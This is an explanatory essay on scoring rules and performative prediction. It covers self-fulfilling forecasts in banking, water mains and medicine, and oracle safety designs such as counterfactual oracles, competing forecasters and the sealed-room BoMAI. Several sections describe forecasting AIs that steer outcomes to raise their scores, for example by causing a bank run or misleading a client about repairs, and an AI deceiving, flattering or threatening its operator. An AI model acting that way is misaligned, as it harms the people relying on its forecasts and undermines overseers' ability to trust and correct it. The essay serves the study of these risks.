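A *scoring rule* assigns a number to a forecast once the outcome is known. The rule is *proper* if forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true beliefs, and *strictly proper* if any other forecast gives them a worse one. Under the *logarithmic rule*, a forecaster who gives an event probability p scores ln p if it happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. A forecaster who is certain and right gets the best possible score, 0, while one who is certain and wrong gets an infinite penalty. Developers train language models on the same measure with the sign reversed.

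Suppose the true chance that a pipe is leaking is q. The forecaster's expected score is

q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

The expected score's derivative with respect to p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p = q. The curve bends downwards everywhere, so this is the maximum. If the true chance is 70 per cent, announcing 70 per cent gives an average score of −0.611, compared with −0.765 for announcing 90 per cent and −0.693 for announcing 50 per cent.

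The proof holds q fixed while p varies. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point out that most work on scoring rules makes this assumption, and that McCarthy explicitly assumed in 1956 that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event.

Honest forecasters also score better on some questions than on others. Under the logarithmic rule, an honest forecast of an event with a 50 per cent chance scores −0.693 on average, compared with −0.325 at 10 or 90 per cent and −0.056 at 1 or 99 per cent. A forecaster who can affect the event therefore scores better by making the outcome more predictable. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, attributes this incentive to strictly proper rules in general and adds that, in the worst case, dead people are much easier to predict than living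 ones.

### When the chance depends on the forecast

A *performative prediction* is one that changes the probability of the thing it predicts. Write f(p) for the chance of an event after people have read the forecast p and reacted to it. A forecast is *self-consistent* if

f(p) = p,

so that it is still correct after the reaction. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

If people's reactions vary smoothly with the forecast, at least one self-consistent forecast always exists. If their reactions change abruptly, there may be none. Suppose the water company replaces any main that its oracle gives more than a 30 per cent chance of bursting this winter. One old main has an 80 per cent chance of bursting if left alone and a 1 per cent chance if replaced. A forecast above 30 per cent will be far too high because the company will replace the main, and a forecast of 30 per cent or less will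 be far too low because the company will leave it in place. Boeken and colleagues give a similar example from the Covid-19 pandemic, in which a forecast of many infections prompts the measures that prevent them.

An oracle that maximised its logarithmic score would announce about 31 per cent for the old main, just high enough to get it replaced, and would score −0.379 on average. Announcing 80 per cent would also get the main replaced, but would score −1.596 on average. Steering the decision does the town no harm in this case, but the engineers learn nothing about the main from the number.

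### A forecaster that brings on a bank run

In an example from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces p, the chance of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

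The last term is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so the self-consistent forecasts are 10, 60 and 90 per cent. Most depositors stay calm after a forecast of 10 per cent, but a forecast of 90 per cent frightens enough of them to come true.

An AI that maximised its expected logarithmic score would choose none of these. If it announces 97 per cent,

f(0.97) = 0.97 − 1.5 × 0.87 × 0.37 × 0.07 ≈ 0.936

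expected score ≈ 0.936 ln 0.97 + 0.064 ln 0.03 ≈ −0.252.

| Announced chance of a run | Chance after the announcement | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 8.6% | −0.301 |
| 10% | 10% | −0.325 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.673 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.325 |
| 97.3% | 93.7% | −0.252 |
| 99% | 94.3% | −0.271 |

The best announcement is a 97.3 per cent chance of a run, which makes the actual chance 93.7 per cent. The AI has made a run almost certain when it could have announced 10 per cent and kept the bank fairly safe. It has also overstated the danger, giving the bank a 2.7 per cent chance of avoiding a run when the true chance is 6.3 per cent.

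Exaggerating improves the AI's score because a small misstatement lowers it very little. Raising the announcement above 90 per cent makes a run more certain, and the AI scores better on events that are nearly certain. Beyond 97.3 per cent, the growing misstatement lowers the score more than the added certainty raises it. An AI that started at 10 per cent and tried only small changes would exaggerate in the other direction and settle at about 5.5 per cent.

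The AI has to know f to find the best announcement. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the forecaster knows how people will react and that its users don't.

### How wrong is the best-scoring forecast?

The bank's reaction curve is invented, but much of what happens there is general. Write G(p) for the expected score of an honest forecaster when the chance of the event is p. Any smooth proper scoring rule for a single event can be written in terms of this curve, and announcing p when the chance is f(p) earns an expected score of

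S = G(p) + G′(p)(f(p) − p).

Its derivative is

dS/dp = G″(p)(f(p) − p) + G′(p)f′(p).

The part containing f(p) − p rewards accuracy, and it vanishes at a self-consistent forecast. The part containing f′(p) rewards influence. It is the rate at which the chance changes with the announcement, multiplied by how much the forecaster gains from that change. A self-consistent forecast between 0 and 1 can therefore be the best-scoring one only if the influence part is also zero there. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the probability of this is zero if the reaction curve is smooth and drawn at random from a reasonably spread-out distribution.

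Setting the derivative to zero gives the error of the best-scoring forecast:

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p)/G″(p).

For the logarithmic rule, G′(p)/G″(p) is p(1 − p) ln(p/(1 − p)). At the AI's best announcement in the bank example, this ratio is about 0.095 and f′(p) is about 0.376. Multiplying them gives an error of about 3.6 percentage points, which matches the table.

The formula also implies a limit on the error. If moving the announcement by one point never moves the chance by more than L points, the error is at most about 0.22L under the logarithmic rule and at most 0.5L under the quadratic rule, which penalises a forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome. If L is 0.2, these limits are about 4.5 and 10 percentage points. A forecast that has little influence on the outcome therefore can't be very wrong because of that influence, although it can still be wrong for other reasons.

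For an event with two possible outcomes, designers can make the limit on the error as small as they like by choosing a rule for which G′/G″ is tiny. If G′(p) = exp(Kp), then G″(p) = K exp(Kp), and the error can't exceed L/K. But this makes the stakes very uneven. With L = 1 and a permitted error of one percentage point, K has to be 100. The same small misstatement then lowers the model's expected score about 17 million times as much when the true chance is two-thirds as when it is one-half, so a model trained on this rule might learn very little about events with even odds. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a tight guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially.

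Even a nearly accurate forecaster may score higher with one self-consistent forecast than with another. Under the exponential rule, the score for an honest forecast rises steadily with p, so the newspaper's AI would announce close to 90 per cent and cause the run. Designers could reverse the rule to favour 10 per cent, but they would need to know in advance which outcome was better. Although a bank run is clearly worse than no run, people disagree about which election result is better.

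With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction with a given L. The smallest error that designers can guarantee shrinks no faster than in proportion to L. Suppose the newspaper's forecast covers a run, a government rescue and business as usual. The AI can shift probability between these outcomes with little direct effect on its score, while depositors react by making the result more predictable. With two outcomes, it can only overstate or understate one probability, which leaves far less room for this.

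### Simulated forecasters

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, provides a formula for a simple case. The chance of an event starts at p₀ and moves a fraction α of the way towards whatever the forecaster announces. Under the quadratic rule, if α is less than one-half and nobody audits the forecaster, the best announcement is

p₀ + α(2p₀ − 1)/(2 − 4α),

cut off at 0 and 1. If p₀ is 70 per cent and α is 0.2, the forecaster announces 76.7 per cent and the chance becomes 71.3 per cent. If α is 0.4, the forecaster announces certainty, although the chance has risen only to 82 per cent.

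The direction of the distortion depends on how people react. In Chan's other model, a near-certain forecast brings the odds closer to even, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because they think the election is won. The best-scoring forecast then understates the favourite's chance. Chan proves that, in both models, no strictly proper rule makes p₀ the best announcement unless p₀ is 0, 50 or 100 per cent. Penalties for misreporting reduce the distortion but don't remove it, and he admits it is unclear how to impose them on an algorithm.

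In simulations by Oesterheld and colleagues using the quadratic rule, with two outcomes and linear reactions, the largest errors reached the theoretical limit for values of L up to 0.5. For larger values the errors shrank, because the actual probability followed the announced one so closely that almost any announcement became nearly correct.

They also generated 1,000 random worlds with five outcomes each, of which 948 finished within the time limit. The announced and true probabilities were an average distance of 0.10 apart, about what an AI would produce by overstating one outcome's probability by 7 percentage points and understating another's by the same amount. In a quarter of the worlds, the distance was at least 0.138. These errors are large enough to matter, but the reactions were random matrices, so we can't use the simulations to estimate how strongly real readers respond to forecasts.

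### Forecasting each option separately

The water company could have avoided its difficulty by asking what would happen under each choice. The oracle could then answer "80 per cent if you leave the main, 1 per cent if you replace it". Both numbers would be right, because the forecast affects the main only through the company's decision, and each number is for a specified decision. Boeken and colleagues prove that a correct forecast of this kind always exists if the specified choices account for all of the forecast's influence. If they don't, there may be no correct forecast.

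A forecaster can still gain by influencing the choice. Hudson repeats an example by Othman and Sandholm, which can easily be adapted to pipes. Suppose one repair has a 50 per cent chance of lasting the winter and another has a 25 per cent chance, and the company picks whichever has the higher forecast. An honest oracle gets the better repair chosen and scores −0.693 on average. If it falsely gives the better repair a 20 per cent chance and forecasts the other accurately, the company picks the worse repair and the oracle's average score rises to −0.562. The company will not discover the false forecast, because it never carries out the better repair. Hudson proposes making forecasters compete, while other designs score an oracle only when nobody reads its forecast.

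### Does ordinary training reward steering?

The calculations so far assume that the forecaster chooses the announcement it expects to score best, taking into account the announcement's own effects. One possible objection is that ordinary training doesn't reward this. A model trained on records from 2015 can't change what happened in 2015, so accounting for how people might react to its forecasts wouldn't improve its score.

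Even training on live forecasts need not reward steering. In ordinary gradient training, the program takes the outcome as given and changes the model slightly towards a forecast that would have scored better for that outcome. The average change is proportional to

G″(p)(f(p) − p).

This kind of training leaves out the part of the derivative that rewarded influence, so the changes average zero only when the forecast is self-consistent. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that it settles on a nearby self-consistent forecast if the forecast's influence is weak enough.

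Retraining the newspaper's AI shows what this protects against. Suppose the newspaper repeatedly announces the chance of a run that its previous announcement produced. Starting from 55 per cent, successive announcements are about 54, 52 and 51 per cent, reach 14 per cent after twelve rounds, and then approach 10 per cent. Starting from 65 per cent, they rise towards 90 per cent. In both cases the AI ends up honest and has no incentive to cause a run, but whether depositors panic depends on the first announcement.

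Hudson lists four ways in which steering could arise without anyone training for it. In one, the model searches over possible forecasts and gives the one with the best expected score. Developers might build it to do this, or it might learn to. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a common form of reinforcement learning, which tries out forecasts and strengthens whichever score well, would restore the reward for influence.

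Steering could also arise because people or programs select among models. If newspapers keep the forecasting AI with the best record, they will choose one that announces 97.3 per cent over an honest one that announces 10 per cent, even if no one designed the first to frighten depositors.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated selection of this kind in a very small experiment. A model had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so its best immediate prediction was zero for each. However, predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict at the next step. Models trained by ordinary gradient descent did not do this. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many copies of a model and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. This often produced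 models that did, because a copy that had made its own task easier scored better at the next comparison.

The same change made users' interests shift faster and further in a simulated news recommender. Moving the copies between separate environments, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, prevented steering in the small tests but worked poorly in the recommender. Both settings were built to make steering possible, so the experiments show that selection can produce it, but not how often developers' real training methods do.

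Another of Hudson's routes depends on how a model generalises. On old records, "report what you believe" and "report whatever will score best" produce identical forecasts, so a model could learn either rule and get the same training score. The difference would appear only when the model had information that people would read its forecasts. In his remaining route, developers may one day build powerful models without gradient-based updating, and the reassuring argument about gradients would then no longer apply.

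The objection is therefore a good reason not to expect every trained forecaster to steer outcomes. It is much weaker as a guarantee against steering, because it covers only the training step, not what developers do before and after it.

### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Forecasts can also do harm when the system isn't steering the outcome. Hospitals use statistical models to predict patients' outcomes, and doctors may change treatment in response. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) how such a model can make patients' outcomes worse while its measured performance stays the same or improves.

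In a hypothetical case based on realistic medical assumptions, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. It wants to spare some of them the side effects, so it decides to keep treating only those likely to live longest. Researchers use old records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours are less likely to survive that long, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose treatment are the ones it was helping, while the centre continues to treat patients who don't benefit.

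Some invented figures show why the model still looks good. Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour. With radiotherapy, 60 of the slow-growing group and 40 of the fast-growing group survive for six months. Without it, 60 of the slow-growing group still survive, but only 20 of the fast-growing group do. Under the new policy, 20 more people die within six months.

Researchers often judge such models by their *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen survivor received a better prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. In this example the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups now differ more. An inspector who looked only at the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

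A model is *calibrated* if, for example, 40 per cent of the patients it gives a 40 per cent chance of survival do survive. Checking calibration would reveal a change here, because the model still predicts 40 per cent for the fast-growing group but only 20 per cent survive. However, a beneficial model can lose its calibration too. If doctors give preventive drugs to everyone with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of those patients have one, and the predicted risks are then too high. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that changes treatment can stay calibrated only if the change has no effect on the patients concerned.

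Retraining can hide the harm again. A model retrained on the new records would predict 20 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so doctors would continue to withhold radiotherapy, and 20 per cent would survive. The forecast would be honest, calibrated and self-consistent, but every year patients would die earlier than they would have with radiotherapy.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved their results for patients who differ in a single two-valued feature and for hospitals that had treated either everyone or no one. In their numerical experiment, harmful models appeared even without extreme treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. The patients were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how often hospitals make this mistake. But doctors do use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid aggressive treatment of patients with a poor outlook.

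*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical rule that denies a form of artificial lung support to patients whose predicted chance of survival is less than 10 per cent. If the model predicts that stem-cell transplant patients fall below that threshold, they stop receiving the treatment and their survival may fall further. The treatment might later improve enough to save them, but the hospital would have no new records to show it.

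It can be impossible to tell from one patient's death whether the prediction caused it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. A patient whose doctors withdraw treatment may have been about to die anyway, and the record looks the same whether or not that was so. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This would help stop a model from learning from its own effects, but would leave it with less data.

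Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict what would happen under each treatment. In the invented example, such a model would predict 40 per cent survival for a fast-growing tumour with radiotherapy and 20 per cent without, which would clearly favour treatment. But if the centre has always treated everyone, its records contain no untreated patients, so an oracle confined to those records has no data for the comparison. To test whether a model helps, van Amsterdam and colleagues would give it to some caregivers at random, withhold it from others, and compare their patients' outcomes.

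## Can an oracle be given no stake in the effects of its answers?

A forecaster that causes a bank run by predicting one gains from the run only because someone later scores the forecast against the outcome. Removing the score would remove the incentive to cause a run, but also the incentive to be accurate. Designers need a reward that depends on accuracy but not on what people do after reading the answer.

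### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose deciding at random whether people may read an answer. Their *counterfactual oracle* writes its answer, and most of the time it then receives zero reward and shuts down before people read the answer. On rare occasions an *erasure* occurs instead, and the answer goes only to an automatic system. This system waits for the outcome, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle accordingly.

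Let H be the event that the answer stays hidden, and let I_H equal 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. If F is the quantity to forecast, o the oracle's answer and S a proper scoring rule, the reward is

R = I_H × S(F, o),

and its expected value is

E(R) = P(H) × E(S(F, o) | H).

The oracle can't change P(H), which a random device controls. It can't change F in the cases that count either, because nobody has read o. The usual proof that honesty earns the best score therefore works again, and the best answer is

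o = E(F | H),

the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer.

For the water company's old main, an oracle that maximised an ordinary logarithmic score would announce about 31 per cent, just enough to get the main replaced. A counterfactual oracle would announce 80 per cent, because that is the chance of a burst if the company sees no forecast and does nothing. The company would then replace the main, and the forecast would no longer match its chance of bursting, but this would not lower the oracle's score. This is the right behaviour for warnings. Holtman (2021) observes in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* that people who ask about future risks hope the prediction will prevent the predicted event.

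The design also puts no limit on the length of answers. Unlike a low-bandwidth oracle, a counterfactual oracle can answer many questions at once, and it receives the sum of its scores if the answers stay hidden.

### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, that had to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people did see it, investors and customers reacted, and a company earned

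profit = 0.7 × (profit without a forecast) + 0.6 × (forecast).

The company would earn 6 if nobody saw a forecast. A counterfactual oracle therefore forecasts 6, but once people read this, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A self-consistent forecast p must satisfy p = 4.2 + 0.6p, which gives 10.5. That forecast would be exactly right only because it had raised the company's profit by three-quarters.

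The network learned only from hidden forecasts. Its error on those fell to zero, but its error on the forecasts that people read did not. According to the formula, even a perfectly trained network would be wrong on the forecasts people read by 30 per cent of each company's original profit. If people asked about every company equally often, its typical error would be about 4.4.

The experiment shows which number the design produces, but it doesn't test whether the design would restrain a manipulative system. The network could not plan how investors would react, and ordinary training on hidden forecasts would have given the same result without any mention of escape.

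### What the hidden answers cost

Only hidden answers are scored, and they are rare by design, so training feedback is rare too. If one answer in a hundred stays hidden, getting 5,000 scores takes 500,000 questions. Scoring also has to wait for the outcome, so a forecast of a share price in three months can't be scored until then.

Each score also requires withholding an answer from somebody. If the forecast for the old main stays hidden, the company leaves the main in the ground, where it has an 80 per cent chance of bursting. With a thousand such mains and a one per cent chance of hiding each forecast, the company should expect about eight extra bursts. Hiding answers less often would reduce the damage without changing the oracle's best answer, but it would slow training in the same proportion.

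Only questions whose answers an automatic system can score are suitable. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if, whenever it stays hidden, someone still gives patients the treatment and reports the result to the scoring system. "What should we do about the leaks?" is unsuitable because it has no outcome that a program could look up. Scoring also requires information from outside, which gives an oracle with a fixed data store a new input. Because the scoring system reads every hidden answer, an answer that exploited a fault in the system could earn a high reward without being accurate. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that there is no such fault.

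The forecast, E(F | H), describes a world without the answer, but a company that intends to publish the forecast and act on it may need to know what will happen afterwards. Withholding the forecast can also affect events. If engineers normally receive a forecast every Monday and find a blank screen one week, they may inspect the mains themselves. The oracle would account for these inspections and predict a lower risk than the company would face if it had never had an oracle.

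The engineers might also turn to another oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid. The example of the company that would earn 6 shows why. Suppose investors who find the first forecast hidden always ask a second oracle, and nearly always get to read its answer. The second oracle forecasts 6, and the company earns 7.8. The first oracle can predict this, so its best answer rises from 6 to about 7.8. With a third oracle as a backup, it rises to about 8.9, and with a long enough series it approaches 10.5, the self-consistent forecast that the design was meant to avoid. To avoid this, the first oracle would have to forecast E(F | H₁, H₂), the profit if both answers stay hidden, but its reward depends only on whether its own answer stays hidden.

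### Drawing the incentive

A diagram can show why the counterfactual oracle has nothing to gain from influencing events. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) draw a system's decisions, its rewards and the rest of its situation as boxes and circles, joined by arrows that show which things affect which. They use the diagram to find the parts of the world that the system would benefit from controlling. The system has an *intervention incentive* on X if being able to set X, as well as make its own decisions, would raise the highest expected reward it could get.

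By their theorem, a diagram allows an intervention incentive on X only if a chain of arrows still leads from X to a reward after removing any arrows that bring the system information it has no use for. Without such a chain, the incentive is absent whatever the probabilities and rewards are. A chain shows only that some probabilities and rewards would create the incentive, and the real ones might not.

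An ordinary oracle's answer affects the world because people read it, and the world affects the oracle's reward because the outcome determines whether the answer was right. The oracle can therefore gain by changing the world through its answers. The counterfactual oracle tosses a biased coin to determine which of these two links to remove. Either nobody reads the answer, or the reward doesn't depend on the outcome.

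| | Can the answer affect the world? | Can the world affect the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary oracle | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual oracle, answer read | Yes | No |
| Counterfactual oracle, answer hidden | No | Yes |

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents the same design as two copies of the world. People read the answer in only one copy, and the reward depends only on the other.

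These diagrams are good for finding bad incentives, but they contain only the arrows the designer thought to draw. If an answer can crash the scoring program, the diagram should have an arrow directly from the answer to the reward, but a designer who doesn't know about the fault will leave it out.

### Hiding the answer in the model instead

Holtman suggests a way to avoid losing answers. His oracle learns a model of the real world from its records, then makes a second version in which people always see a blank screen. It works out which answer would best match the outcome in the second version and displays that answer in the real world. The water company would get its 80 per cent warning every time, because the blank screen and the burst main occur only in the model.

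However, the learning system has to predict what people do when they see a blank screen, and its records contain no blank screens if every answer is shown. Armstrong and O'Rourke's random erasures supply this missing data, so Holtman treats them as a kind of deliberate exploration. He also suggests using records from times when the answer was about something else. If yesterday's answer was about pipes in the northern district and revealed nothing about the southern ones, yesterday's records can show how engineers treat southern pipes without a forecast. This works less well if an alarm in the north drew repair crews away from the south.

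The evidence for each answer is weaker too. Erasing a forecast allows it to be tested against a real outcome that it did not influence. Holtman's oracle compares its answer with an outcome from its own model, so an error in the model can make a bad answer look good. The second-oracle problem also remains if the people in the model respond to a blank screen by consulting another machine.

### Paying two forecasters to compete

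Counterfactual oracles are least helpful when people want to compare options. For example, a company might ask for a forecast of how each possible repair would turn out. If the answer stays hidden, the company chooses a repair without advice and can score only the forecast for that repair. If the company instead reads every forecast and scores the one for the repair it picks, the oracle can raise its score by steering the choice.

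In the example of two repairs adapted from Othman and Sandholm, the better repair had a 50 per cent chance of lasting and the other had a 25 per cent chance. The oracle gave the better repair only a 20 per cent chance, so the company chose the other one. This false forecast raised the oracle's average score from −0.69 to −0.56.

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no *symmetric* scoring rule can solve this for a single forecaster when the client always chooses the option with the best forecast. A rule is symmetric if it doesn't favour some outcomes over others, so its designer doesn't have to say which outcomes are good. Hudson discusses two earlier ways round the result. The company could choose at random, giving every option some chance, but it would then sometimes have to carry out a terrible one. Or it could let the forecaster choose and pay the forecaster in proportion to how well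 things turn out, but this means writing down what counts as a good result, which the oracle's supporters had hoped to avoid.

Hudson's own remedy is to put the same question to two forecasters and pay each the difference between their scores:

payment to A = (A's score) − (B's score).

Any gain for A is an equal loss for B. If the company picks an option that is easy to predict, both scores rise but the difference between them doesn't change, so neither forecaster benefits from steering the company towards it.

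The company also needs a rule for combining the forecasts. Under Hudson's *optimistic* rule, it takes the more favourable forecast for each option and then picks the option that looks best. The table shows the results of the two repairs when both forecasters know the true chances.

| A's forecasts | B's forecasts | Repair chosen | Expected payment to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Better | 0 |
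| Better repair at 20% | Better repair at 20% | Worse | 0 |
| True | Better repair at 20% | Better | +0.22 |
| Worse repair at 60% | Worse repair at 60% | Worse | 0 |
| True | Worse repair at 60% | Worse | +0.25 |

Hudson's proof follows the same pattern. The two payments add up to zero, and a forecaster can always get zero by copying its rival, so each one's expected payment must be zero whenever neither can do better by changing its forecasts. If both understate the better repair, either one can switch to an honest forecast, which gets the better repair chosen and reveals the other's error. If both exaggerate the worse repair, either one can switch to an honest forecast and gain when the repair fails. In both cases the honest forecaster's expected payment is above zero, so the pair of lies is not stable. Against an honest rival, no lie has an expected payment above zero.

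Hudson also proves that any symmetric scoring rule that makes forecasters honest about the best option and gets the client to choose it must be zero-sum in this way. Developers are therefore unlikely to create such incentives by accident.

The guarantee does not fully cover the options that the company rejects. Both forecasters could give the worse repair a 10 per cent chance instead of 25 without losing anything. If the company wanted to keep that repair in reserve, it would have a poor estimate of how long it might last. The company could pick options on which the forecasts differ, which would make honesty the only stable policy for every option. But real forecasts almost always differ slightly, so the company would then be choosing repairs based on the forecasters' errors.

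Whoever asks the oracle also has to describe the options in enough detail. Hudson imagines a professor who asks which restaurant to visit without mentioning the dishes. A forecast that he won't enjoy his meal may persuade him to order something cheap, which makes the forecast come true. Listing every dish at every restaurant would prevent this but make the list long. Hudson shows that the professor can find the best option by repeatedly dividing the list in two and asking which half to keep, so 1,000 options need about ten rounds.

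### When the forecasters know different things

Hudson's proofs depend heavily on the strong assumption that both forecasters know the true probabilities, as a small example shows. Suppose the company averages the two forecasts. Hudson proves that this is also safe if the forecasters share the same knowledge and the client weighs risks consistently. Both forecasters know that the first repair has a 50 per cent chance of lasting. A knows that the second has only a 10 per cent chance, but B believes it has a 45 per cent chance.

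If A reports its forecasts honestly, the averages are 50 per cent for the first repair and 27.5 for the second. The company picks the first, and A earns nothing. If A instead gives the first repair a 2 per cent chance, that repair's average falls to 26 per cent and the company picks the second. A's forecast for the second repair is right and B's is badly wrong, so A can expect to earn 0.29. A therefore gains by steering the company to a repair that, by its own forecast, will probably fail.

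The optimistic rule would block this trick, since B's honest forecast of 50 per cent for the first repair would stand. But the rule is safe only when no forecaster is mistakenly optimistic. If B wrongly believed that the second repair had a 60 per cent chance, the company would choose it even if A were honest.

Hudson tested the method in a toy environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated client with random preferences chose among the actions, usually favouring those with the best forecasts. The training deliberately rewarded steering by adjusting each model to account for how its forecasts changed the client's choice.

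Models that trained alone became the most accurate about whichever action the client chose. But their accuracy across all eight actions improved at first and then fell sharply, and the client's results stopped improving at about the same time. Under zero-sum training, accuracy across all eight actions and the client's results both kept rising. In one version of this training, the model competed against an identical copy of itself. In the other, *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a network, made the same model produce two different forecasts. The two versions did about equally well.

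A second test began with models that had already learned to steer. Competition between two different forecasts eliminated steering faster and more completely than removing the reward for it did. Hudson suspects that the client tried a wider range of actions with two different forecasts, but did not test this explanation. The dropout results are mildly reassuring about forecasters that disagree, but both forecasts came from one model with the same training, so the results are a weak test of what happens when one forecaster knows something the other doesn't.

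### A sealed room and a short horizon

These methods suit forecasts because a forecast can eventually be scored against what happens. Many other requests, such as one for a promising research plan, need a person to judge the reply. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), a system for such requests that still has nothing to gain from changing the outside world.

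BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters rewards between 0 and 1. No information can leave the room while the door is shut. If the operator presses the button to open it, the computer first ends the episode and records a reward of zero for every remaining step. Suppose an episode has ten steps and BoMAI persuades the operator to leave after the sixth. BoMAI gets zero for the last four steps, and its total reward is fixed before the operator can do anything outside.

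BoMAI chooses its text to maximise the reward for the current episode alone. A plan to gain power in the outside world can't work until the door opens, so it can't raise that reward. Most systems that maximise reward do have an incentive to gain power, since they could secure high rewards permanently by taking control of whatever supplies them. Cohen and colleagues call a system without this incentive *unambitious*.

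The operator is not there as a safeguard. BoMAI would gain from flattering, misleading or even threatening the operator, who enters its rewards. Cohen and colleagues consider whether it might threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator rewards it well. They don't think this is extremely dangerous, because BoMAI could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could leave the room and do nothing.

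Deception is more likely, since the operator has to reward an answer before anyone can test it. If a water engineer asks which pipes are leaking, she must enter the reward without leaving the room to check them, so BoMAI gets as much reward for a convincing list as for a correct one. Cohen and colleagues argue that people could discover such errors later and improve the procedure, for example by asking in the next episode for the best argument against the previous proposal. This works only if that proposal does no serious damage in the meantime.

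*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), a later version of the work, sketches a variant of BoMAI that would aim to inform its operator. Each episode ends with a description of some event, and the operator states how likely it is. The variant tries to maximise the logarithmic score of this forecast, so it does well by leaving the operator better informed. A log records how such events turn out. The variant predicts the log as if its answers could not affect it, which is meant to keep it from causing the events it has led the operator to expect.

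### What the theorem assumes

The locked door makes outside plans useless, but BoMAI has to learn this from experience. It might instead conclude that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory finally holds. It could then try to trick the operator into starting something outside that later alters the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this belief fits every past episode as well as the correct one does, so more data of the same kind won't show which is right. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring causal diagram doesn't guarantee a well-behaved agent.

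Their solution is to make BoMAI favour models of the world that need little memory while an episode is running. A model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens only has to keep track of the room. One in which outside events can change the current reward has to keep track of those events too. In the 2019 version, a model that uses ℓ units of memory during the episode starts with a weight proportional to

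β^ℓ, where 0 < β < 1.

If β is one-half, twenty extra units of memory reduce a model's starting weight by a factor of about a million. BoMAI always acts on the single model to which it currently assigns the highest probability.

The theorem concerns *benign* models, in which the current episode's rewards don't depend on anything that BoMAI's actions cause outside. As β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually acts only on benign models approaches 1. Cohen and colleagues also prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who takes over some episodes to show it what to do. It consults the mentor less often as it has less to learn.

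These results rest on several assumptions:

- The true description of the world is among the models that BoMAI considers, and the mentor's way of acting is among the policies it considers.
- Every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.
- The room really does keep information in.

To satisfy the first assumption, BoMAI has to consider something like every world that a computer could simulate, which no real machine could do. Cohen and colleagues say that the algorithm is intractable, but they hope its safety features will carry over to practical systems.

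The evidence for the memory assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues took programs that had performed better than average on ten standard control tasks and compared the number of quantities describing each task with the width of the smallest successful neural network. Tasks with more quantities generally needed wider networks. A task with 3 quantities needed a layer of 8 units, while a walking robot task with 24 needed 400. But a harder version of the walking task, also with 24 quantities, needed 1,600, so the number of quantities was clearly not the only influence. The tasks compared were also unrelated, whereas the assumption is about adding an outside world to a model of a room. Cohen and colleagues present the figures as preliminary and suggest testing pairs of tasks in which one contains the other.

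The theorem also gives no date by which BoMAI becomes safe, and Cohen and colleagues have only an informal argument for the period before that. They expect BoMAI to learn that opening the door stops the rewards, perhaps from episodes led by the mentor, long before it understands the outside world well enough to make plans there. That order seems likely for a system that starts out knowing nothing, but much less likely for one built from a language model, which would start with detailed knowledge of the world.

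### Pursuing the reward as written

All of this reasoning assumes that a system pursues the reward its designers wrote down. Everitt and colleagues state this as the key assumption behind their diagrams in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks*. They describe the reward as a kind of fiction, because a system may never receive another one after its training has finished. They expect the system to keep acting as if it were pursuing the reward from training, and think this way of predicting behaviour will work better as systems become more capable.

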